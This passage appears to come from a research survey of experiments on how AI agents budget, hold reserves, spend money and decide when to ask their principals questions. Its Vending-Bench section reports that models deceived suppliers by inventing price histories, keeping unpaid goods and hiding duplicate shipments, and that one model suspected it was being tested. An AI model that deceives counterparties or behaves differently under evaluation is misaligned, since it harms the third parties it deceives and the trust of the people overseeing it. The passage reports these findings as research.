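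The two studies have conflicting results on *demand chasing*, which means moving the next order towards the latest demand. The seller in these experiments already knows the distribution of demand, so the latest demand does not help predict the next. Liu and colleagues found that after the largest forecasting errors in the main test, GPT-4o moved towards the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases. People did so in 17% to 38% of cases and usually left their orders unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that models chased demand less than people do.

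The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Liu and colleagues counted how often orders moved towards the latest demand, however small the change, while Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation between each order and the previous demand. A model that always moved its order 1% of the way towards the latest demand would score 100% on the first measure but only about 0.14 on the second. An assistant that adjusted its reserve this slightly after every urgent request would do little harm.

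### Larger stocks that didn't prevent shortages

Zhao and colleagues also tested a setup in which stock carries over from one period to the next and delivery times are unpredictable. This is closer to the situation of an assistant that must request more credits before it runs out.

| | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods with a shortage | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
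| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

Qwen-2.5-72B held almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often. GPT-4o held nearly twice as much as GPT-4.1 and ran out far more often. These models presumably had plenty of stock in some periods and too little in others. A principal therefore can't tell whether a reserve protects her from its average size alone. She also needs to know how often her assistant ran out and whether it asked for more in time.

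In the *beer game*, four agents form a supply chain from factory to shop, and each orders from the next one up. All five models overestimated demand, and orders became more variable as they passed up the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had no anchoring in the newsvendor problem, did worst, with up to 29 times as much variation at one stage as at the stage below. Letting Qwen-2.5-72B's agents see information about their partners cut the increase in variability by more than half. Assistants that request credits from one another could amplify requests in the same way if each adds a margin because it can't see what the others hold.

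The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can write a short program to calculate the answer. But the experiments supplied the price, the cost and, in the newsvendor problem, the whole demand distribution. An assistant usually has to estimate these from what its principal has told it.

### Advice on saving over a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied what a model recommends when ordinary people describe their own finances. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts: one describing their situation, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 of the responses. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

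Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from the age of 22. For each simulated year:

1. The program chose a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaced the figures in the prompt with those of the simulated person and sent the result to GPT-5.2.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
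4. The program drew that year's changes in pay, employment and investment returns, which set the starting point for the next year.

GPT-5.2 had no memory of the advice it had given in earlier years. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with the respondents' actual finances and with the best plan in an economic model with the same risks.

The advice produced much larger buffers than people hold. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Keeping money readily available came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. The recommended saving rate also rose with risk, as the theory of precautionary saving predicts. It was about 4 percentage points higher when a prompt mentioned conditions such as inflation or a recession.

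To see what preferences would justify this much saving, Choukhmane and colleagues estimated a *discount factor*, the weight that a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. It is normally a little below 1. The advice implied 1.034, which gives well-being 20 years from now almost twice the weight of well-being today. A person with this discount factor has none of the impatience that limits a buffer-stock saver's reserve. Advice from two other models implied similar factors, 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash.

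Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend a high savings target because people tend to save less than advisers tell them to. That could make sense for advice, but an assistant that moves the money itself will hit the target exactly, so it should leave out any margin meant to offset people's undersaving.

### Building a buffer and then not using it

When a simulated person lost their job, their income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage. In the economic model, spending barely fell, because people drew on their savings. The model already accounts for the fact that people often return to work at lower pay, which makes some caution after a job loss reasonable.

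Real people also cut their spending sharply when they lose a job, but many of them have little saved, whereas the simulated people had substantial savings they could have used. GPT-5.2 recommended nearly the same cut when Choukhmane and colleagues added the person's full financial details to every prompt, so the problem wasn't that it didn't know about the savings.

A buffer is useful mainly because its owner can spend it when something goes wrong. Suppose a principal earns 100 a year and saves 10 a year for five years. In the sixth year her income falls to 50. If she uses her savings, she can still spend 100 that year. If her assistant cuts her spending to 50 instead, she has gone without 10 a year for five years and is no better off that year than if she had saved nothing.

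She still has the 50 and could spend it later. But GPT-5.2 also recommended spending savings slowly in retirement. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's assets, while the economic model almost always withdrew more.

If credits expire, there may be no later chance to use them. In the earlier example with ten credits, an assistant that held three in reserve and never spent them would produce a total value of 280, while one that kept no reserve would produce 400. Someone who checked only the size of the reserve would think the first assistant was managing the credits well, so a test of reserves should include an emergency and record whether the assistant spends the reserve on it.

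### What a more structured prompt changed

Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, in which they gave the person's age, income, savings and other details, stated assumptions about investment returns, taxes and state pensions, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, the implied discount factor fell to 0.99. Spending dropped less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and retirees used more of their savings. The recommended saving rates clustered less at round numbers. GPT-5.2 still rarely recommended rebalancing existing investments.

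Since adding the financial details alone had made little difference, most of the improvement probably came from the stated assumptions and the instruction to plan over a lifetime. A principal could do something similar by telling her assistant what a reserve is for and when to release it, such as "use this to keep my spending steady if I lose a client". An assistant without such an instruction might ask for one when it sets up the reserve, so that it has the answer in an emergency, when the principal may be too busy to reply.

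The wording of a principal's request can also change her reserve without her intending it. When Choukhmane and colleagues used only prompts from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice, the simulated people had about $100,000 less by age 60 than with prompts from people who had, almost entirely because they saved less. Recommendations also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the median standard deviation of recommended annual spending was about $3,200.

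These results are about advice, and the simulation assumes that everyone follows it. GPT-5.2 also ran at its low reasoning setting and had to answer in 200 words or fewer. An agent that reasons for longer and remembers why it built the reserve might handle a job loss better.

### How people save and what they leave unused

In *Knowing When to Splurge*, Manger and Matthews (2021) tested precautionary saving with a game that 1,214 Canadians played online. Each simulated life had 24 periods. Players' income started at 10 units a period, rose by one unit every two periods, and fell to zero for the last six. They also had to pay a random expense of 2 to 10 units every period. The more evenly they spent, the better their chance of winning a $50 gift card.

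Some players had compulsory insurance, which cost 2 units a period and paid 5 units towards any large expense. After an adjustment for their lower income, insured players had about 6 units less in savings at the start of the last period (22% of the average of 27). Theory predicts this if people save partly as a precaution.

Players' savings varied more with temperament than with insurance. Those at the top of a scale of financial risk-taking saved about 13.5 units less than those at the bottom. An assistant with information only about a principal's income and bills would therefore lack much of what it needs to estimate how large a reserve she wants.

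Many players also saved too much. Spending evenly would have meant about 7 units a period after expenses, and no expense was larger than 10, so about 17 units would have been enough for the last period. The average player still had 27, though individuals ranged from a debt of 57 to savings of 140. The game didn't reward total spending, so players had less reason to use everything than someone living on the money would.

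People may also leave things unused because an item starts to seem special once they have passed up a chance to use it, as in Rifkin and Berger's notebook experiment. Each missed occasion can then raise the standard for the next one. A person who decides that an ordinary dinner isn't good enough for a bottle of wine may later decide the same about a birthday.

This can't explain why GPT-5.2 recommended leaving savings unused after a job loss, because it had no memory of passing up earlier chances to use them. An assistant that reads a log of its own past decisions might treat a long series of refusals to spend as evidence that the reserve is for something exceptional. Researchers could test this with a version of the notebook experiment by giving one group of assistants an early task that was a poor use of a credit, giving another group no such task, and then offering both groups the same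 worthwhile task. If the first group spent less often on the worthwhile task, its record of refusals would be affecting its decisions.

### Running a business for a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can manage money over a much longer series of decisions. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

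The newest scores come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a mid-November Chinese report on results posted by Andon Labs. Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Small gaps in the middle of the ranking mean little, because scores vary between runs. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than any of these models earned.

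Claude Fable 5.2's result shows that caution can be expensive. The model placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the model's reluctance to take risks. The model also recognised the benchmark and suspected that events such as a supplier's closure were tests, so it might order differently for a real business.

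The benchmark scores models on their final cash, which rewards investing early. Money spent on stock comes back with a profit, and the model can then buy more. A model that kept its $500 would run out after 250 days of fees, and its run would end soon afterwards. Most of the resources an assistant holds don't earn a return when spent. Credits spent on sorting emails, for example, don't produce more credits. The owner in the benchmark also has no other wants and never needs to withdraw money during the year. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can manage working capital, but weaker evidence that it can decide how much to keep for a principal's later wants.

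Under the model's instructions, unrealised profits also don't count, so stock left in the machine at the end of the year adds nothing to the score. The best strategy is to stop reordering in the final weeks and sell what remains, but a real owner who planned to stay in business would want the machine full the next day.

The final balance leaves out some costs that a principal would have to pay. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at a price of, say, $10 per million. A model can also raise its final balance by being dishonest. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a real business, the owner might have to pay for those goods later or find a new supplier.

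## Experiments on agents given a budget to spend

Unlike the vending-machine agents, which could earn back what they spent, many assistants get a fixed budget for a task. Since late 2025, researchers have run several experiments with fixed budgets of money, tokens or *tool calls* (requests to an outside program, such as a search engine). Many agents managed their budgets badly even within a single task. We can learn less from these experiments about whether an agent would save something for later, because in most of them any unspent budget disappears when the task ends.

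### Showing an agent what it has left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents difficult questions to answer by searching the web and opening pages. In the main test, an agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. Some agents also had *Budget Tracker*, a short text after every tool result that stated how much of each allowance they had used and had left. Budget Tracker began with advice on pacing, such as running three to five searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget was left, and only one when less than 30% was left. The score was the share of correct answers.

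On one set of 1,266 questions, Budget Tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 14.6%. Without it, the agent averaged hardly more searches when allowed 100 (14.2) than when allowed 30 (13.8). With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent scored 12.8% and cost 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker, it needed a limit of 100 and cost 9.9 cents per question to do about as well.

Agents with the tracker gained mostly by using their calls better rather than by spending less. When both versions had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker searched slightly more and cost 6.8 cents instead of 5.2, but answered more questions correctly. In a test on 500 programming tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the success rate from 36.8% to 55.4% with almost no change in the number of calls.

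Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS. After it finds an answer that passes its own checks, it uses the remaining budget for new attempts and then picks the best answer. This raised accuracy to 24.6%, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed. But it cost about $1.10 per question, and each extra correct answer cost roughly $8 more than with the ordinary agent. An agent should use its remaining searches if they would otherwise be worthless, as in this experiment, but a principal who pays for each search may prefer to keep the money.

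### Forecasting whether a plan will fit

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which every tool call had a price. Each of the 765 tasks came with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools costing between 5 and 50 units per call. An answer counted only if it solved the task within the budget. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini saw the prices and its running total, but still overspent on about a third of the tasks and passed only 30.9%. GPT-5 nano overspent on about an eighth and passed 48.5%.

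Their system, *INTENT*, checks each paid call before the agent makes it:

1. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call returns what the agent wants.
2. It estimates the probability ρ that each call will work, and divides the call's price c by ρ to allow for retries.
3. It lets the call go ahead if the agent can afford it and γ × Σ c/ρ is no more than the remaining budget, where γ sets how cautious the check is.
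4. Otherwise, it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan, so that the agent can find a cheaper one.

Suppose 50 units remain, and the plan needs one call that costs 10 and works half the time, and another that costs 30 and works three-quarters of the time. Dividing each cost by its success rate gives a forecast of 20 + 40 = 60. With γ = 1, INTENT would block the first call because 60 exceeds the remaining budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues used γ = 0.5, which lowers the forecast to 30, so INTENT would allow the call.

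With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini passed 63.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano passed 76.0%, and neither ever overspent. With a simpler method that only ruled out calls the agent couldn't afford, they passed 44.9% and 57.2%, respectively. INTENT also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average spending from 43.4 units to 24.9, leaving about half the budget. The score didn't reward unspent budget, but a principal could use the same check to protect a reserve by subtracting the reserve from the remaining budget. With a reserve of 25 in the example above, only 25 units would be available, and INTENT would block the call.

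The forecasts use extra tokens. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as a plain agent when both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and 2.4 times as many when both ran on GPT-5 nano. None of these tokens counted against the 50 units.

### Training agents to respect a limit

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested whether small models could learn to manage a budget without an outside system. They used two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the main tasks, the agent wrote code to operate simulated apps, with a limit on steps, app requests or tokens. The prompt included the total budget and suggestions for saving it, and the agent saw the remaining amount after every step.

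The untrained models did poorly with this information. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of the tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. With a limit on tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time. Similar information had helped in the Budget Tracker experiments, but those mostly used much larger models, and the experimenters enforced the limit from outside.

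Lamb and colleagues then compared ten *budget-shaped rewards*, training rewards that depend on spending as well as success. The simplest, Gate, gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 for anything else. Gate-Neg also subtracts 1 for any overspending, even if the agent completes the task. Dual subtracts more when agents often exceed the budget and when the current overspend is large.

Training with most of these rewards worked better than training on success alone. Dual had the smallest average gap from the best result at each budget, at 2.9 percentage points, followed by Gate at 3.3. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its gap was 6.0 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that its harsh penalty made agents hesitate near the limit, which would be a form of needless hoarding. The difference between Dual and Gate may be due to chance, because most results come from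 a single training run. When the researchers repeated training with another of the rewards, success rates varied by about ten points at some budgets.

The trained agents also generally used more steps and tokens when the stated limit was higher. A principal who tells such an assistant it may spend up to $500 could get a more expensive result than if she had said $100, even if she meant $500 only as a ceiling. Two of the ten rewards, Linear-Cost and Sigmoid, penalize spending even when the agent stays under the limit, so they give unspent budget some value during training. But training fixes that penalty in advance, so it can't reflect what a particular principal will want later.

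To ask for more budget in time, an agent also has to notice early that it won't have enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' work to them turn by turn and asked how much more they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models tended to underestimate how much they would need. On failed attempts, they usually still expected to succeed after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

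### Buying data from honest and dishonest sellers

In the Agent Money Benchmark, Chen and colleagues had each agent buy data with very small but real payments in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per unit. In the 80 payment tasks, a client asks a question and sets a spending limit, and simulated sellers offer the data needed to answer it. In one task, the agent must value three companies and settle some bets, spending no more than $0.024 on data. To pass, the agent must get the answer, the payments and the expense report right.

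Of the payment tasks, 27 mainly test calculation and accounting, 27 test buying data on a tight budget, and the other 26 are adversarial. In the adversarial tasks, sellers may quote more than the listed price, charge twice for the same item or deliver the wrong data. The benchmark also has 76 research questions about live financial markets, such as why the betting odds on an interest-rate cut had moved. Each question has its own data budget, and answers are scored out of 100.

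Across all 12 models, agents passed 94% of the budget tasks, 85% of the calculation tasks and 66% of the adversarial tasks. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | All payment tasks passed | Adversarial tasks passed | Research score | Cost per research question | Waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 73.6 | $2.21 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.5% | 100% | 68.4 | $0.29 | $24.6 |
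| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 96.2% | 65.2 | $0.47 | $26.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 100% | 68.8 | $1.43 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.8% | 96.2% | 52.3 | $1.53 | $33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 26.9% | 54.3 | $0.24 | $58.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 46.2% | 43.5 | $2.70 | $66.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 7.7% | 42.4 | $0.03 | $70.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones, so an agent that stays within a budget may still pay a bad charge. Agents paid nearly half of the repeat charges and accepted above-list prices in 60 of 343 cases. These two traps made up 112 of the 141 successful scams. An agent can avoid both by checking its receipts and the listed price before paying.

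In the task with the $0.024 limit, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed, spending $0.022 in total. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001 and failed, although its total of $0.013 left its client with more money. If the aim is to find agents that can be trusted with larger sums, the benchmark is right to fail Sonnet, because it paid all nine repeat charges it was asked to pay and Opus paid none. But the benchmark's waste figure will then differ from the amount the client lost.

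### What the waste figure measures

Chen and colleagues first add up the cost C of each task, including data purchases and *inference*, the computation needed to run the model. They then assign each task a wasted share u. For payment tasks, u is 0 if the agent passes and 1 if it fails. For research questions, it is the share of the available marks that the answer missed. The wasted share of spending in each part of the benchmark is

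r = Σ C × u / Σ C,

and the waste per $100 is 50 × r for payments plus 50 × r for research, as if the client spent half the money on each.

For Claude Fable 5.2, r is 2.7% for payments and 39.2% for research, which gives $1.35 + $19.60, or about $21. Almost all of this comes from research, where the model spent less than a cent per question on data and $2.20 on inference. The $21 therefore mostly reflects inference spent on incomplete answers, and very little reflects bad purchases.

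On payment tasks, a small mistake can add far more to the measured waste than it cost. A duplicate charge of $0.001 makes the whole run's cost count as waste, including inference, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's average payment run cost $0.44.

The research formula can also penalise an agent for spending more to get a better answer. Suppose an agent spends $2 on one question and gets full marks, then spends 10 cents on another and gets none. Its waste is 0.10/2.10, or about 5%. If it had spent $2 on the second question and earned half marks, the client would have had a better answer, but the agent's waste would have been 1/4, or 25%. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the marks on average, but 65.5% after weighting by cost, because it spent most on the questions it answered badly. Counting every research question equally would nearly close the gap between Astra and Fable in the published ranking, cutting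 Astra's waste from $32.9 to about $16 and Fable's from $21.0 to about $15.

The formula also ignores how much an agent spends overall. If an agent halved the cost of every run without changing its results, its waste per $100 would stay the same. At the published costs, $100 buys about 45 research answers from Claude Fable 5.2, with an average score of 74, or about 340 from GPT-6.1 Sol, with an average score of 68. Using Fable instead of Sol costs $1.92 more per question and adds about five marks. Whether that is worth it depends on the shadow price of the money, which the waste figure leaves out.

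### When several tasks share a budget

Some experiments make tasks compete for the same budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives a model an exam with a point value for each question and one token budget for the whole exam, and *R³-Bench* (2026) does something similar with a contest. Both report that models divide the budget poorly. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) also makes the model answer in a fixed order, so it can't recover tokens it spent on an early question. In all three, the model gets every question at the start, so it never has to save tokens for questions it hasn't been given. *PORA* (2026) adds a controller that decides before each step whether to "preserve" or "spend" a thinking budget, but it saves the budget only for later steps of the same task.

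*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) is closer to the assistant's problem. An agent receives 60 maths problems of eight types, one at a time, without knowing which types are common. It can write up to three reusable scripts, each of which solves the current problem and all later ones of its type. A script for a rare type leaves one fewer for the common types. In an equivalent game with coloured balls, four models used 4% to 28% of their choices on a colour they were seeing for the first time. When they had to write scripts, they used 88% to 100% of them on a type they were seeing for the first time. Claude Opus 4.8's share rose from 4% to 99%.

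Writing a script at first sight was less of a mistake than it appears from these figures. Wang and Xu calculate that an agent that knows only that there are eight types can expect 37.0 points if it waits for a type to appear twice before writing a script, and 36.7 if it doesn't wait. Waiting was much better in the actual test, by 43.0 points to 34.6, because Wang and Xu had made three types far more common than the rest and ensured that a rare one appeared early. But the models behaved very differently in two versions of the same problem, so an assistant that reasons well about reserves in the abstract may forget about them once it starts work. The two GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made this worse.

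| Experiment | Does unspent budget add to the score? | Do later tasks use the same budget? | Can the agent ask for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Tracker | No | No | No |
| INTENT | No | No | No |
| Budget-shaped rewards | Only in training, with two of the ten rewards | No | No |
| Agent Money Benchmark | No | No | No |
| BAGEN | No | No | No, but it can declare the task impossible |
| AllocBench | No | Yes | No |

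An agent that always spent its whole budget could get a top score in most of these experiments, as long as it spent the money well and stayed within the limit.

### A two-task test

An experiment on whether an agent spends or keeps its budget needs at least two tasks that draw on the same balance, and the agent must do the first without being sure that the second will arrive. Suppose an agent has ten credits, which expire after the second task. It can spend all ten on a thorough version of the first task, worth 70 to the principal, or four on a basic version, worth 40. A second task may then arrive that needs six credits and is worth 60. At the start, the agent can ask the principal whether the second task is coming. She knows, but answering takes attention worth 4 to her.

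| First decision | Second job comes | No second job | Expected value at 10% chance | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the thorough version | 70 | 70 | **70** | 70 | 70 |
| Do the basic version and keep six credits | 100 | 40 | 46 | 70 | **94** |
| Ask, then choose | 96 | 66 | 69 | **81** | 93 |

The agent should spend the credits when the chance of the second job is below about 13%, keep them when it is above about 87%, and ask when it is in between. Keeping the credits at 10% loses 24 compared with the best choice, as does spending them at 90%. An agent that always spends or always keeps would therefore do badly in one of these cases.

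An agent that always asked would lose only 1 in each of the outer cases (10% and 90%), so some runs should have each question take more attention. If a question took attention worth 16, asking would not be the best choice at any of the three probabilities, and an agent that always asked would lose 13 in each outer case.

Researchers could vary the rules to see whether the agent notices. If the principal could replace six credits at a cost of 12, the agent should always do the thorough version, because she could top up if the second job came. If each unspent credit were worth more than 5 to her at the end, the agent should always keep six credits.

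The researchers should score each decision by its expected value, so that an agent doesn't gain or lose from luck. In some runs they could tell the agent the probability of a second job. In others they could give it a record of 20 earlier sessions, with a second job in 2, 10 or 18 of them, and let it estimate the chance. The agent should do the actual work as well as answer an abstract version of the question, because the models in AllocBench behaved differently in the two settings. The second job should arrive in some runs, as in any test of a reserve.

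## Experiments on when agents ask

The agents in the fixed-budget experiments could not ask anyone questions. Other researchers have let agents question a user before acting and measured whether the answers were worth the trouble. Agents that estimated the value of an answer often did better than agents that asked whenever they were uncertain, but the tests cover only what users want from the current task.

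### Estimating what an answer is worth

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, a program that has a language model estimate the value of information at each turn:

1. The model lists several things the user might have meant and rates how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible actions and scores each one against every meaning on the list. The weighted average score of the best action, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
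3. It drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answer under each meaning, and works out how good its best action would be after each answer. Subtracting the effort of reading the question and answering it gives the value of asking.
4. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

If the user can correct the result, REVOIR also adds the expected value of a second attempt and subtracts the effort of writing the correction. Acting then also provides information, because the user's reaction shows what she meant.

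Suppose a principal asks her assistant to print a flyer on special paper. There is a 70% chance she wants it in colour and a 30% chance she wants it in black and white. The right version is worth 40 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. Answering a question takes attention worth 3 to her, and making a correction takes attention worth 4.

| Situation | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The first print is final | 28 | 37 |
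| She can correct a draft on screen | 38.8 | 37 |
| She can have it reprinted, but a wrong print wastes paper worth 20 | 32.8 | 37 |

In the last row, acting now is worth 40 − 0.3 × (4 + 20) = 32.8. If the wasted paper is worth more than 6, the assistant should ask first. So an action that someone can correct may still use up something she can't get back. REVOIR's formula can include such a loss, but the costs in the experiments covered only messages.

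In the first experiment, the program answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user. When its answer was final, it was more accurate than agents that reasoned freely about whether to ask. Two methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a comparison using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, where the user could correct answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. More reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4-mini better at asking, and above the low reasoning setting it rarely asked for clarification.

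The second experiment used simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An agent that always asked satisfied about 50%. A model trained to ask satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, because it isn't yet designed to alternate freely between questions and actions that leave the task unfinished. It also looks only one question ahead. An assistant that makes several purchases during a task would need to alternate between questions and actions and look more than one question ahead.

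### Changing the price of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested a similar method with a fixed charge for every question. They compared it with an agent that keeps asking until its stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several thresholds and used the best one for each task and charge, which an assistant serving a new principal couldn't do.

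The agents guessed an animal from a list of 100, diagnosed a patient with one of 15 possible conditions, predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopped based on vague requests. A correct diagnosis added ten times as much to the score as a correct animal guess. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores after deductions for questions. Dong and colleagues combine the first two tasks, and the combined scores correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis.

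| Domain | Charge per question | No questions | Best confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.70 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.70 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The method did much better than the threshold at guessing and at choosing flights, but no better at shopping. At the higher charge, the shopping agent did best by asking no questions.

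The largest gain Dong and colleagues report is 1.36 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diagnosis. It occurs at a charge of 0.05, the middle of the five they tried, although they describe it as a gain in high-cost settings. The gain was 0.34 at 0.01 and 0.84 at 0.02. At 0.10 the method scored 0.90 less than the best threshold, and at 0.20 it scored 0.96 less than an agent that never asked. A second set of Gemini results in the paper shows a smaller gain at 0.05: 0.26 over an agent given a simple instruction to ask when necessary.

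The losses at high charges suggest that the model overestimated what it would learn. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the charge, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. An assistant that overestimates the value of its questions this way will harm a busy principal most, because she has less time to spare for unnecessary ones.

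The value-of-information method responds to stakes, which a confidence threshold ignores. In one pair of dialogues, both agents faced the same penalty per question. When identifying an animal, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer, while the threshold agent needed 17 to reach its threshold. When diagnosing a patient, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and got it right. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is equally unsure about a $5 purchase and a $500 purchase should be more willing to ask about the $500 one.

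### Asking before the money is gone

An answer can also arrive too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 task instructions that each lacked some information, then supplied it partway through the work. They measured progress relative to the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask, so the results show the effect of timing alone. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

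| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Office work: the goal | 12% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

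In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start, and learning it at 50% hardly helped. In code repair, information supplied as late as 90% still beat no information, whatever kind was missing. This contradicts the abstract by Gulati and colleagues, which states that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The groups were small, with 18 to 28 combinations of model and task in the tool-use and code-repair rows above.

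They explain the effect of timing by *commitment*, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If C(t) is the commitment at time t, the value of an answer is at most

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

This limit assumes that nobody can undo the earlier actions. A programmer can often delete a file and start again, which may be why late answers still helped with code.

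The natural measure of commitment for a consumable is the share already spent. If an assistant is about to spend its principal's last $40 on a dataset, an answer can save up to $40 until the moment of payment, after which it can't affect the purchase. If the assistant spends $1 at each of 40 steps, an answer after ten steps can still save up to $30. The deadline for asking therefore depends on when the assistant pays. If the purchase comes at step 90 of 100, the assistant can wait until step 89 to ask, and it may find the answer itself by then.

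The study's data are only indirect evidence on this, because its tasks involved no money or stock that could run out and the researchers didn't time the information around a purchase. The nearest measure is the number of early actions that a fully informed agent didn't take. In code repair, this number rose from 0.7 when the information came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. If the principal paid for each action, she would have lost that money even when the late answer made the repair succeed. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on waste.

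Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office-work sessions in which the agents could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The agents asked 72% of their first questions between a quarter and halfway through the work. Those questions would all have come too late if the agent had to spend the resource a quarter of the way through.

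### A limit on questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* tests a cap on the number of questions instead of a charge. Eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no cap, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. With a cap of one, two or three, the system refused any questions beyond the cap, and the agent had to continue without those answers.

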